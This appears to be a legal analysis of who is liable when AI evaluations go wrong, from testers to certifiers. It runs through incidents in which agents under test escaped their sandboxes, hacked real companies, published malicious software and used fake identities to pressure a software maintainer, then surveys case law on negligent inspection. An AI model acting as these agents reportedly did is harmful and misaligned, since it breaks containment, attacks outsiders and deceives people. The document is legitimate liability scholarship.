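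In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that some of the actions came close to causing it.

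A negligence claim fails without damage. But if the project had accepted the code and users had suffered harm, their lawyers could have found plenty of evidence of carelessness in AISI's own report. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI caught the problem through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the test live. It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, so it would struggle to argue that they were impractical here.

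### The tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises run with Irregular, a private evaluation company. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

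Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in an exercise built by the same partner. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude mistook the internet for a simulation. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

OpenAI was running its own test when the Hugging Face break-in happened, so no outside evaluator could share the blame. It had meant to seal the agents off from the internet. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the incident, although as far as it knows, no AI has ever hacked LASST itself. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates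 sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant sue over an unlawful business practice only if it has lost money or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the break-in. This argument has some support in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), where the state's supreme court accepted that an organization could sue over staff time it had diverted to counter a practice that threatened its mission. LASST is seeking court orders and legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

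California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

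OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That complaint may be fair, but it could hurt the next evaluator whose test escapes, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable if every major lab has seen it.

### Negligence in containing the test

Suppose that in the hospital case the model itself locked the hospital's files, with no outside attacker involved. It got out of the test network during the evaluator's three weeks of testing, and a patient was injured. The patient would have a much easier claim than in the original version. The evaluator's own testing created the danger, so the general duty to avoid physically injuring other people would very likely apply.

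In the English case Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), seven young offenders slipped away at night from an island where three officers were supposed to be supervising them. They boarded one yacht and ran it into another. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the officers could owe a duty of care to the damaged yacht's owner, because they had control over the offenders and damage to nearby boats was a likely result of letting them escape. An evaluator whose model escapes a test is arguably in a worse position than the officers, because the evaluator told the model to break into computers.

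The patient would still have to show what the evaluator did wrong. An open internet connection that the evaluator believed was closed is good evidence of a mistake, since someone could have checked it. The Anthropic runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so anyone watching had plenty of time to intervene. Evaluators can answer that they followed common practice. Courts take that defense seriously but can find a whole industry careless, and it has become much weaker since the disclosures of July and August 2026.

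American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. A claimant might argue that it applies to an unfiltered hacking model, by comparing the model to stored explosives. But Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If so, reasonable care would have been enough to prevent them, and negligence is the better claim.

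The hospital itself may have trouble recovering all its costs. If the model only copied passwords, the hospital would have to pay investigators and replace the passwords, but a court might treat those costs as purely financial loss.

### Interference with computers

Trespass to chattels, the tort of intentionally interfering with someone's movable property, can cover computers. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former employee had sent unwanted emails to thousands of Intel employees. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. An AI agent that briefly looked around a hospital's network might cause too little disruption for this tort, but one that locked the hospital's files would cause enough.

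Intent is harder to prove. A person who deliberately uses someone else's property commits this tort even if they think it is their own. An evaluator that pointed a model at a real company's address, believing it was part of the test, could therefore be liable. If the model picked the target itself, the claimant would have to argue that the evaluator was substantially certain the model would attack somebody outside the test. Few evaluators would have been that certain before July 2026.

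### Computer misuse laws

Hacking statutes appeal to victims because some let them recover the cost of investigating a break-in and repairing the damage. But legislators wrote these statutes to target people who break in knowingly.

| Law | Required state of mind | Can the victim sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Usually intentional access without authorization; under one provision, the resulting damage can be unintended | Yes, typically if losses reach $5,000 within a year, but not for negligently designed software |
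| California Penal Code section 502 | For the access offense, knowingly accessing a computer, or causing access to it, without permission | Yes, if the victim owns or leases the computer or data and suffered a loss |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | For basic hacking, intent to gain access and knowledge that it is unauthorized; impairing a computer can be reckless, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorized | The Act itself creates no civil claim |

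An evaluator intends its model to break into the simulated network and has permission to do that. If the evaluator sincerely believes the model can't reach anything else, it does not know that it is causing unauthorized access. Carelessness about the network settings would not normally substitute for that knowledge.

LASST faces this problem because it relies on section 502 to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful. It also cites California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An evaluator uses the model it tests, so the rule would apply to it too. But the rule only removes a defense, so a claimant must still prove knowledge where the claim requires it.

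One possible source of a company's knowledge is the model itself. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". The law often treats a company as knowing what its employees know, but extending that rule to an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor a legal person, would be a big step. The evidence would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but making it clearer that they were real did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that they were real.

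The staff's knowledge is a safer basis for a claim. LASST alleges that agents had already reached the internet by May 26, that OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on July 5, and that it resumed testing on July 7, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI's staff understood by then that the agents were getting out, LASST can argue that they knowingly let the escapes continue. Bonta alleges instead that the company "ignored or missed" the signs. Ignoring a sign comes much closer to knowledge than missing one, which suggests negligence. An evaluator that receives an alert should therefore stop the test before investigating, as AISI did.

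A safe harbor for good-faith testing could protect evaluators from some of these claims. But one based on the developer's consent wouldn't protect an evaluator whose test enters a hospital's network, because the developer can't authorize that access.

### Who controlled the test

When a developer supplies the model and an evaluator supplies the environment, a court would look at who controlled each thing that failed. The 2026 incidents differ considerably in who had that control.

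| Test | Internet access | Safeguards | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI allowed it deliberately | AISI switched off the developers' filters, as its arrangements with them allowed | AISI's security staff noticed and stopped the runs |
| Anthropic with Irregular | A misconfiguration in Irregular's environment left it open | The models deliberately ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards | Anthropic found the incidents in later reviews |
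| OpenAI | OpenAI tried to block it, and the agents got around the barrier | OpenAI ran the models without its production filters | Hugging Face told OpenAI days later, according to Bonta |

AISI had all three kinds of control, so it would be the obvious defendant if its test had caused damage. It could still blame a developer that had hidden a known danger, because suppliers of dangerous things generally have to warn users about the risks they know of. Anthropic could answer that its published system cards had already described milder forms of the same reckless behavior.

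Blame is more evenly balanced between the two companies in the Irregular incidents. A victim could blame Irregular for the open connection, and Anthropic for running unfiltered models without checking the connection or limiting where the models could search. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Defense One (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular could cite that remark in its defense, but it describes how Anthropic chose to respond and is not an admission of sole legal fault.

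A client is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence. American courts make an exception for some inherently dangerous work, and a victim could argue that testing a hacking model without filters qualifies. The developer might then be liable for the evaluator's mistake, but the evaluator would remain liable too. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If an evaluator accepts such requirements and ignores them, a victim could use them to show which precautions the evaluator failed to take.

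### Suing a government evaluator

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so a claim against it is a claim against the Crown, the legal name for the UK's central government. Nobody could sue the Crown in tort until 1948, when the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 made it liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer would be. The claimant has to show that an employee committed a tort, for example by carelessly opening the network. In such a claim, the court can award damages but can't issue an injunction against the Crown. A group like LASST that wanted to change AISI's practices would need judicial review, a separate procedure for challenging government decisions.

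British public bodies have no general immunity from negligence claims. In Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police (2018), officers knocked over a 76-year-old passerby while trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a busy street. The UK Supreme Court held the police liable because their own actions had injured her, and distinguished this from failing to protect someone against a danger the police had not created. If AISI launched a model and failed to contain it, any resulting harm would look more like the injury in Robinson, because AISI would have created the danger itself.

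The United States government has more protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue it for negligence by its employees in cases where a private person would be liable under state law. The victim must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and cannot get a jury trial or punitive damages. The act covers only state-law torts, so it does not allow claims under the federal hacking statute.

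The act also contains the discretionary-function exception, which protects choices based on public policy even when officials choose badly. In Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the Supreme Court said that courts must ask whether the employee had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind that involves policy. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and the family alleged that federal officials had licensed it without receiving required safety data. The Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

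A federal agency would have a good argument for immunity if it deliberately gave a model internet access after weighing realism against risk, but not if it left the connection open by accident, against its own binding rules. So if a federal agency had been responsible in both cases, AISI's decision might be easier to defend under American law than the misconfiguration in Irregular's environment.

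An American victim probably could not avoid the British rules by suing AISI in an American court. In Doe v. Ethiopia (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because part of the wrong had happened abroad, and the relevant exception to foreign governments' immunity covers only torts that take place entirely in the United States.

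The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes contractors, so if a private evaluator ran the test for a federal agency, a victim would sue the firm directly. The firm may have a defense if it did what the government validly authorized and directed it to do. That defense would be weak if the contract required an isolated network and the firm's own engineer had left the connection open.

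## Deciding whether a tester or certifier owes a duty to injured strangers

An evaluator that lets a model escape during a test has created the danger, so it probably owes a duty to the people it injures. The patients in the original hospital case would have a harder time showing that they were owed a duty, because a criminal attacked the hospital with another company's model. American courts do not generally require people to protect strangers from dangers that others created, but they make an exception for someone who takes on a job that other people's safety depends on and does it carelessly. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking, and it is the most likely basis for a patient's claim against an evaluator.

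### The rule in section 324A

The usual wording of this duty comes from section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American tort law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, wrote the Restatement, so a section isn't binding until a state's courts adopt it. Many state courts have adopted section 324A, including those of Kansas and California.

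A claimant must first cross a threshold. The defendant must have undertaken to provide a service to someone else, and should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. California's version, as Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* sets it out, then requires carelessness, physical harm, and any one of three links between the work and the harm:

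- the defendant's carelessness increased the risk of the harm
- the defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the victim
- the client or the victim relied on the defendant's work, and the harm resulted

The section covers free services as well as paid ones, so a nonprofit that tests models without charge is not exempt. But its requirement of an undertaking excludes some defendants. Kansas courts require evidence that the defendant took on an obligation through an affirmative act or intended to provide a service for another's benefit. In the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, the state child welfare agency's statutory duty to investigate abuse reports was owed to the public at large. The agency could owe an individual a duty in tort only if it had undertaken one by its actions or by agreement. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose website says it exists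 to make AI safe for humanity has not promised anything to one hospital's patients. A contract to test a particular model for a particular danger would give those patients much stronger evidence of an undertaking.

The American Law Institute has since replaced section 324A with section 43 of the Restatement (Third), though many courts still use the older text. The law blog post *torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014) quotes the new version. The claimant no longer has to show that the service was "necessary" for anyone's protection, only that the defendant knew or should have known it would reduce the risk of physical harm. Also, under the new version, a defendant "increases the risk" only if the risk rises above what it would have been had the defendant never taken the job. This matters a lot to testers because their usual mistake is to miss a danger that was already there.

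### A magazine's seal and a laboratory's label

On March 30, 1966, a California woman bought a pair of shoes. She wore them that day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was severely injured. The shoes carried the seal of Good Housekeeping magazine, whose publisher, Hearst, had been taking money for it. She sued the shop, the importer and Hearst. She said she had bought the shoes because of the seal, and that Hearst had either tested them carelessly or not tested them.

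The trial judge threw out Hanberry's claims against Hearst, but the California Court of Appeal revived the one for negligent misrepresentation in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969). The court reasoned that Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes, and that the whole purpose of the seal was to persuade people to buy. Hearst therefore owed shoppers ordinary care in deciding which products got the seal. The judges admitted that public policy influenced them more than any traditional legal category.

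Hearst made two arguments that AI evaluators would probably also try. First, it said that calling the shoes "good ones" was just an opinion. The court answered that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert that had examined the shoes, and that anyone who does so can be liable for a careless opinion. If an evaluator writes "we found no evidence of reliable help with cyberattacks," the word "found" may therefore not protect it from liability. Second, Hearst pointed out that the seal promised only a replacement or a refund, but the court held that this promise did not limit a claim for personal injury.

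But the court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable. The seal implied that Hearst had examined samples and approved the general design, so Hearst should not have to pay for one badly made pair. The case was also at an early stage, and nobody had yet proved that the shoes were unusually slippery. The court thought Hearst's argument that everyone knows new soles are slick might have some merit.

Later California courts have kept *Hanberry* narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a magazine owed no duty to a reader who became ill, because it had only printed a tampon advertisement and had not endorsed the product. Severson & Werson, a law firm, describes a case in which a buyer sued over a certificate that allegedly misstated that chickens had been humanely raised. The buyer could not rely on *Hanberry* because the chickens had caused no physical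 injury.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware applied section 324A. In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. He sued the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a nonprofit that had tested the model and included it in a published list of more than 375,000 products.

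UL said it did not approve designs and only checked products against its standards. Judge Edwin Steel called that "straining at words", because UL tacitly approved a product's design by listing it. The county's fire code required extinguishers in apartment buildings and let the official in charge treat a UL listing as proof that a model was suitable.

Steel found no earlier decision on whether a testing company was liable to a stranger. He predicted that Virginia's courts would apply section 324A, and held that UL would have to pay if Hempstead proved that UL had carelessly approved a dangerous design and that the design caused the explosion. For the ruling, he assumed that UL had been careless, which UL denied. UL blamed the manufacturer for poor brazing, which no review of the design would have caught.

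The weak point in Steel's reasoning is that he measured the increase in risk by comparing the extinguisher with one that UL had tested carefully. Suppose that ten of every thousand extinguishers will explode and that a careful laboratory would catch all ten. A careless laboratory that catches none leaves people less safe than careful testing would have, but no less safe than no testing would have. The laboratory has increased the risk under Steel's approach but not under the Restatement (Third). Hempstead might still have won under the newer rule, since the extinguisher might never have reached his building without the listing.

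An AI evaluator that overlooks a dangerous capability could make the same argument as the careless laboratory. The victim would have to show that the evaluator's report changed what happened, for example by persuading the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Dow Chemical's silicone research

Dow Corning, whose parent companies were Dow Chemical and Corning, made silicone breast implants. Dow Chemical neither made nor sold the implants, but it studied the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning over several decades. In May 1995 Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy because of thousands of claims, and many of the women who had brought them focused on Dow Chemical instead.

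Charlotte Mahlum received Dow Corning implants in Nevada in 1985 and had them removed after one ruptured. A jury awarded her and her husband more than $4 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages against Dow Chemical. In Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum (1998), the Nevada Supreme Court struck out the punitive damages and the findings that Dow Chemical had concealed the danger or helped Dow Corning deceive people. But it upheld the compensation under section 324A because the jury could reasonably find that Dow Chemical had undertaken to test whether silicone was safe in the human body and had done so carelessly, and that Dow Corning had relied on its work.

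Six months earlier, in Artiglio v. Corning Inc., the California Supreme Court had decided that Dow Chemical owed no duty to women with the same implants, and upheld a judgment entered for the company without a trial. The court reasoned that Dow Chemical had done general research on a family of chemicals, much of it before anyone sold a breast implant, while Dow Corning had designed, tested and marketed the implants. It concluded that the early research was too remote from the women's injuries to create a duty.

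The courts differed partly for procedural reasons. Nevada's judges were reviewing a jury's verdict and only had to ask whether enough evidence supported it, while California's treated the existence of a duty as a legal question for them to decide. But the women in California were also entitled to have the evidence read in their favor, and they still lost. The courts mainly disagreed about what Dow Chemical had agreed to do. If its job was to find out whether silicone was safe to put in people, a woman with an implant was exactly the person its work should have protected. But if the company had agreed to study the properties of silicones, she was one of countless people who might someday encounter a product containing them.

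Mahlum's victory also depended on proof that silicone had made her ill, and a 1999 review by the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that implants cause disease throughout the body. The review makes the case a weaker precedent for the size of the award but does not affect the point about duty.

A research group that publishes a general method for measuring hacking skills is in roughly the position California described, because it cannot know which developers will use the method or for what. An evaluator that spends three weeks on one named model just before its release is much closer to the position Nevada described.

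Even a tester that finds the danger may avoid liability if its job was defined narrowly. Between 1971 and 1982, an engineering firm twice found emissions above federal limits at a beryllium plant in Reading, Pennsylvania. It told the plant's owners but not the government or the neighbors. A resident who alleged that the emissions had caused chronic beryllium disease sued the firm under section 324A, according to a summary of the Pennsylvania Superior Court's decision in *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011). The trial court ruled for the firm before the case reached a jury. The firm could argue that it had agreed to measure emissions for the plant's owners, not to protect the town.

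### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010. From late 2002, it filled many of them with a cheap, unauthorized silicone gel instead of the approved gel from NuSil, an American supplier. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, the organization designated under EU law to check its products. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and the implant's design, and PIP could not have sold the implants in Europe without TÜV's certificate.

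TÜV made 13 visits between 1997 and 2010 and never found a violation, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, which left TÜV as the obvious company to sue.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it should have visited PIP without warning or at least looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required. In Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017), the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if there are signs that a device may not meet the rules, the body must take all the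 steps needed to do its job. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, emphasizes that the manufacturer is still primarily responsible.

The EU court also said that the notified body's role exists to protect patients, but it let each country decide whether patients could claim damages when the body failed in that role. Four months later the German court ruled for TÜV, saying the company had been entitled to rely on PIP's documents. In 2020, Langenbucher notes, the same court held that patients have no contractual claim against a notified body but may have one in tort, depending on the facts. The common description of the earlier ruling as Germany finding certifiers blameless therefore goes too far.

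French courts took longer to settle the question. Distributors and several hundred patients sued TÜV, and a commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the Aix decision and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

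By then a much larger group of patients had sued. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) changed its position and ruled against TÜV. It accepted 13,456 claims and rejected 6,205 as inadmissible. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that TÜV had to pay each claimant a first installment of €3,000, or roughly €40 million in all. The Paris court also held TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

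The most important evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 of these implants, as many as in the previous three years together, but bought none of the approved NuSil gel. It had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database without adding fake purchases of NuSil gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits from November 2004 onward. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that the lack of NuSil purchases was an obvious anomaly and that TÜV should have responded with a surprise visit. A phone call to NuSil would also have exposed the fraud.

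TÜV's argument that comparing gel purchases with implant production was complicated is weak, because PIP bought none of the relevant gel for a whole year. TÜV said an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of materials, separate one type of implant from the others, and adjust for stocks and canceled orders. The argument would be strong if PIP had bought only a little too much or too little.

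The French and German results conflict less than they seem to. Both countries accepted the EU court's rule that a certifier must investigate further once it sees warning signs. In the German case, nobody had established that there were any. The French courts had evidence from a criminal investigation showing what the records contained and what the auditors had examined. French law also makes a stranger's claim simpler, because the general fault rule in its Civil Code requires a victim to prove fault, damage and a causal link, but not a separate duty of care. This is partly why distributors could claim their losses alongside the patients.

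TÜV's French sister company was liable too, because it had taken part in the audits as a subcontractor. Freelance testers hired by an AI evaluator might also be sued, even if only the evaluator's name is on the report.

The 2023 ruling did not end the litigation. The Aix court had awarded damages for implants going back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this contradictory and sent the damages to the appeal court in Lyon. News coverage has not yet reported a decision from Lyon. On the same day, in *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation criticized the Paris court for the opposite mistake of starting TÜV's liability in September 2006, even though it knew about the missing gel purchases in 2004. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) lists two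 more rulings from 2024 that confirm a certifier can be liable for inspections it should have made.

On January 29, 2026, the Toulon court made the first final awards, of €6,000 to €47,000 each, to 371 women, nearly all of them British. Earlier payments had only been advances. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* quotes the women's lawyer as expecting further decisions over the next two years. TÜV is thus still paying for audits it carried out more than 15 years ago, and most AI evaluators have not existed that long.

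### A light aircraft, a cargo ship and a clothing factory

English courts use a three-part test instead of section 324A. In a new kind of case, they ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were closely enough connected, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Two decisions from the 1990s show that this test can produce different results for inspectors.

In Perrett v Collins (1998), a man had built a light aircraft from a kit and fitted a gearbox that did not match its propeller. An inspector from the Popular Flying Association certified it as fit to fly. The aircraft crashed on a test flight and injured the passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. The aircraft could not legally take off without the certificate, and anyone who got into it depended on the inspector to have inspected it properly.

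In 1986, the cargo ship Nicholas H developed a crack in its hull on a voyage from South America. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that certifies whether ships are seaworthy, first called for permanent repairs. After the shipowner objected to the cost and delay, the surveyor accepted temporary welding and let the ship sail. It sank within days with cargo worth $6.2 million. The cargo's owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

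In 1995 the House of Lords rejected the claim by four votes to one, although it assumed that the surveyor had been careless. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners and capped what a shipowner had to pay, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. A claim against the society would have upset this arrangement and added another layer of insurance. The majority also gave weight to classification societies' role as nonprofits that work for the safety of ships and the people on them. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought a surveyor who carelessly sends a cracked ship back to sea should clearly be liable.

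The Court of Appeal explained in *Perrett* that the shipping decision, *The Nicholas H*, was about insured commercial parties who had lost property, and did not stop an injured passenger from suing. An AI evaluator would have trouble relying on *The Nicholas H* because no treaty divides the risk of AI misuse between developers and hospitals. It could still argue that hospitals can insure themselves against cyberattacks more cheaply than evaluators can insure every hospital. Its nonprofit status might help a little, although that status did not help the Popular Flying Association in *Perrett* or UL in *Hempstead*.

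An evaluator can also avoid a duty if the danger was outside the work it was hired to do. More than 1,100 people died in April 2013 when Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories in Bangladesh, collapsed. The Canadian retailer Loblaw had bought clothes from one of the factories and had hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas to conduct "social audits" of that factory. Social audits look at working conditions such as hours, pay and child labor. Nobody had asked Bureau Veritas to examine whether the building was structurally sound.

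Survivors and relatives sued both companies in Ontario. In Das v George Weston Limited (2018), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case. It applied the law of Bangladesh, where the deaths occurred, under which most of the claims were also filed too late. Because Bureau Veritas had agreed only to a limited audit, it had not taken on responsibility for the building's structure.

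The decision will appeal to evaluators, but it lets a client that suspects a problem leave it out of the contract, and the less an auditor is asked to examine, the lower its risk of liability. A limited scope is also a weaker defense once the result is public. Langenbucher expects the public to assume that an AI certificate covers much more than the narrow question the certifier examined. A summary that names the model and gives a favorable conclusion but leaves the exclusions in an appendix would encourage that mistake. A claimant who relied on it would be closer to the woman in *Hanberry* than to the workers at Rana Plaza.

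### The patients' claim against the evaluator

No court has combined these decisions into one test, but courts tend to weigh similar facts. They are more willing to find a duty if the victim suffered bodily injury, if the outsider examined the particular product that caused it, and if the danger was one the outsider had agreed to look for. They also consider whether the product could have reached the victim without the outsider's approval, and whether the victim had another realistic source of compensation. Plaintiffs in the implant cases pursued the outsiders because the manufacturers had run out of money. A large AI developer could probably pay the hospital's $40 million itself, but a startup might not be able to, so an evaluator that works for startups may be more likely to be the main defendant.

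The patients should be able to meet the threshold requirement of section 324A. The developer hired the evaluator to test whether the model would help with cyberattacks and to advise on safeguards against them, and such work protects people whom attackers might harm. The evaluator could reply that its advice was about the product's appeal, because the developer wanted a narrower filter to make the model more useful to professional defenders. But the filter was still supposed to stop attackers, and an evaluator that specializes in safety would find it awkward to say that it had not been thinking about safety.

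The patients' best argument for linking the evaluator's work to their harm is that the work increased the risk. The evaluator recommended weakening the model's refusal rule, so the patients can compare the released model with the one that would have existed without the engagement. That comparison satisfies even the stricter wording of the Restatement (Third). Hempstead had a weaker argument because UL did not tell the manufacturer to remove a safety valve.

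They could test the argument by running the attacker's prompts against the old rule. If the old rule would have refused prompts that the new filter let through, the evaluator has a serious problem. If the attacker used a trick that would have defeated both, the change of filter made no difference. If the evaluator had only tested the model and missed a weakness, without recommending any change, the patients would have to show that a better report would have delayed the release or led to a stronger safeguard.

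It would be harder to show that the evaluator had taken over the developer's duty to the public. Courts disagree on whether an outsider must take over all of a duty, or only part of it, to be liable. The developer here bought three weeks of help and kept the decision about release. The answer might change if it had closed its own security testing team and made the evaluator responsible for all such work. The nearest comparison is a safety consultant whom an employer hires to reduce accidents at work. When the California Court of Appeal considered whether such a consultant owed a duty to the employer's workers, it noted that the state's supreme court had never applied the rules on negligent undertaking to a safety consultant. An AI adviser's position is therefore uncertain even in California, which has a good deal of law on the subject.

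To prove reliance, the patients do not have to show that they had heard of the evaluator, because Section 324A also counts reliance by the client, and the developer adopted the advice. The patients would look for evidence of what the developer would have done without that advice. An email canceling an internal test "because the outside team has covered this" would help them greatly. If the developer had repeated the evaluator's tests and reached its own view, the evaluator could argue that the developer had relied on its own staff.

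The patients might also have a claim based on the published summary under section 311 of the Restatement (Second), which the court cited in *Hanberry*. That section covers false information that leads to physical harm, whether to the person who relied on it or to third parties whom the speaker should have expected that person's actions to endanger. A patient might argue that a cloud company agreed to host the model because of the summary. Proving that the summary was false would be difficult, since it may have been accurate if the old refusal rule was still in place during testing.

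In England, the patients' claims could be treated differently from the hospital's. An injured patient would cite Perrett, but the evaluator could answer that the aircraft in that case could not legally fly without the inspector's certificate, while the developer needed nobody's permission to release its model. The hospital, claiming for damaged systems and lost income, would have to explain why the reasoning in The Nicholas H should not apply to a commercial victim that could buy insurance.

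In any of these courts, the contract's description of the work could defeat the claim. Suppose the developer had hired the evaluator to test only whether the model could write malicious code, but the attacker used the model to write emails that tricked a nurse into giving up a password. The evaluator would cite Das and argue that it wasn't hired to test emails. That argument should work against a claim based on the test itself, but less well against one based on the summary, which referred to "cyberattacks" in general.

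## Asking whether lack of control protects an adviser

The evaluator in the hospital case will want to argue that it only gave advice and that the developer made the decisions. How well this defense works depends on the claim. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the evaluator had a duty to take care in its own work and whether it failed to do so. An adviser can lose on both points even though someone else made the final decision. Other laws prohibit a particular act, such as running a corrupt business or making a false statement to investors, which an adviser may not have committed.

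### The overheated condominiums

The Beacon is a complex of 595 condominiums in San Francisco. Two architecture firms, Skidmore, Owings & Merrill and HKS, worked on it for more than $5 million. According to the homeowners' association, the homes got so hot at certain times of year that they were unsafe to live in. The association blamed cheap, substandard windows, which the architects had approved, and a shortage of ventilation ducts, which the architects had recommended cutting. It sued the developer and several others, including the architects, who had no contract with the homeowners.

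The trial judge dismissed the claim against the architects before hearing any evidence. The judge reasoned that architects normally make recommendations and that the owner had made the final decision here. The judge gave the association a chance to allege that the architects had dictated the change to the ducts against the owner's wishes, but the association declined. The appeal was therefore a fairly direct test of the defense that the architects had only given advice.

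In *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected the defense. Owners hire architects for their training and judgment, and nobody else on the project had special knowledge of ventilation or windows. The court compared architects to lawyers, who can be liable to the people a client meant to benefit even though the client could have rejected the lawyer's advice.

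California courts decide whether a professional owes a duty to a stranger by weighing six factors, which come from a 1958 case about a notary who botched a will:

- how far the work was meant to affect the claimant
- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the claimant suffered an injury
- how close the connection is between the defendant's conduct and the injury
- how much moral blame the defendant deserves
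- whether imposing a duty would help prevent future harm

The court found that all six favored the homeowners. Most of its opinion contrasted the architects with financial auditors, who in California generally owe no duty of care to their clients' investors. An auditor reviews figures the client produced, often for readers it knows nothing about, who can pay for their own investigation. The architects had shaped the design themselves and knew that people would buy the finished units as homes. Ordinary buyers could not realistically hire a second architect to check the first one's work.

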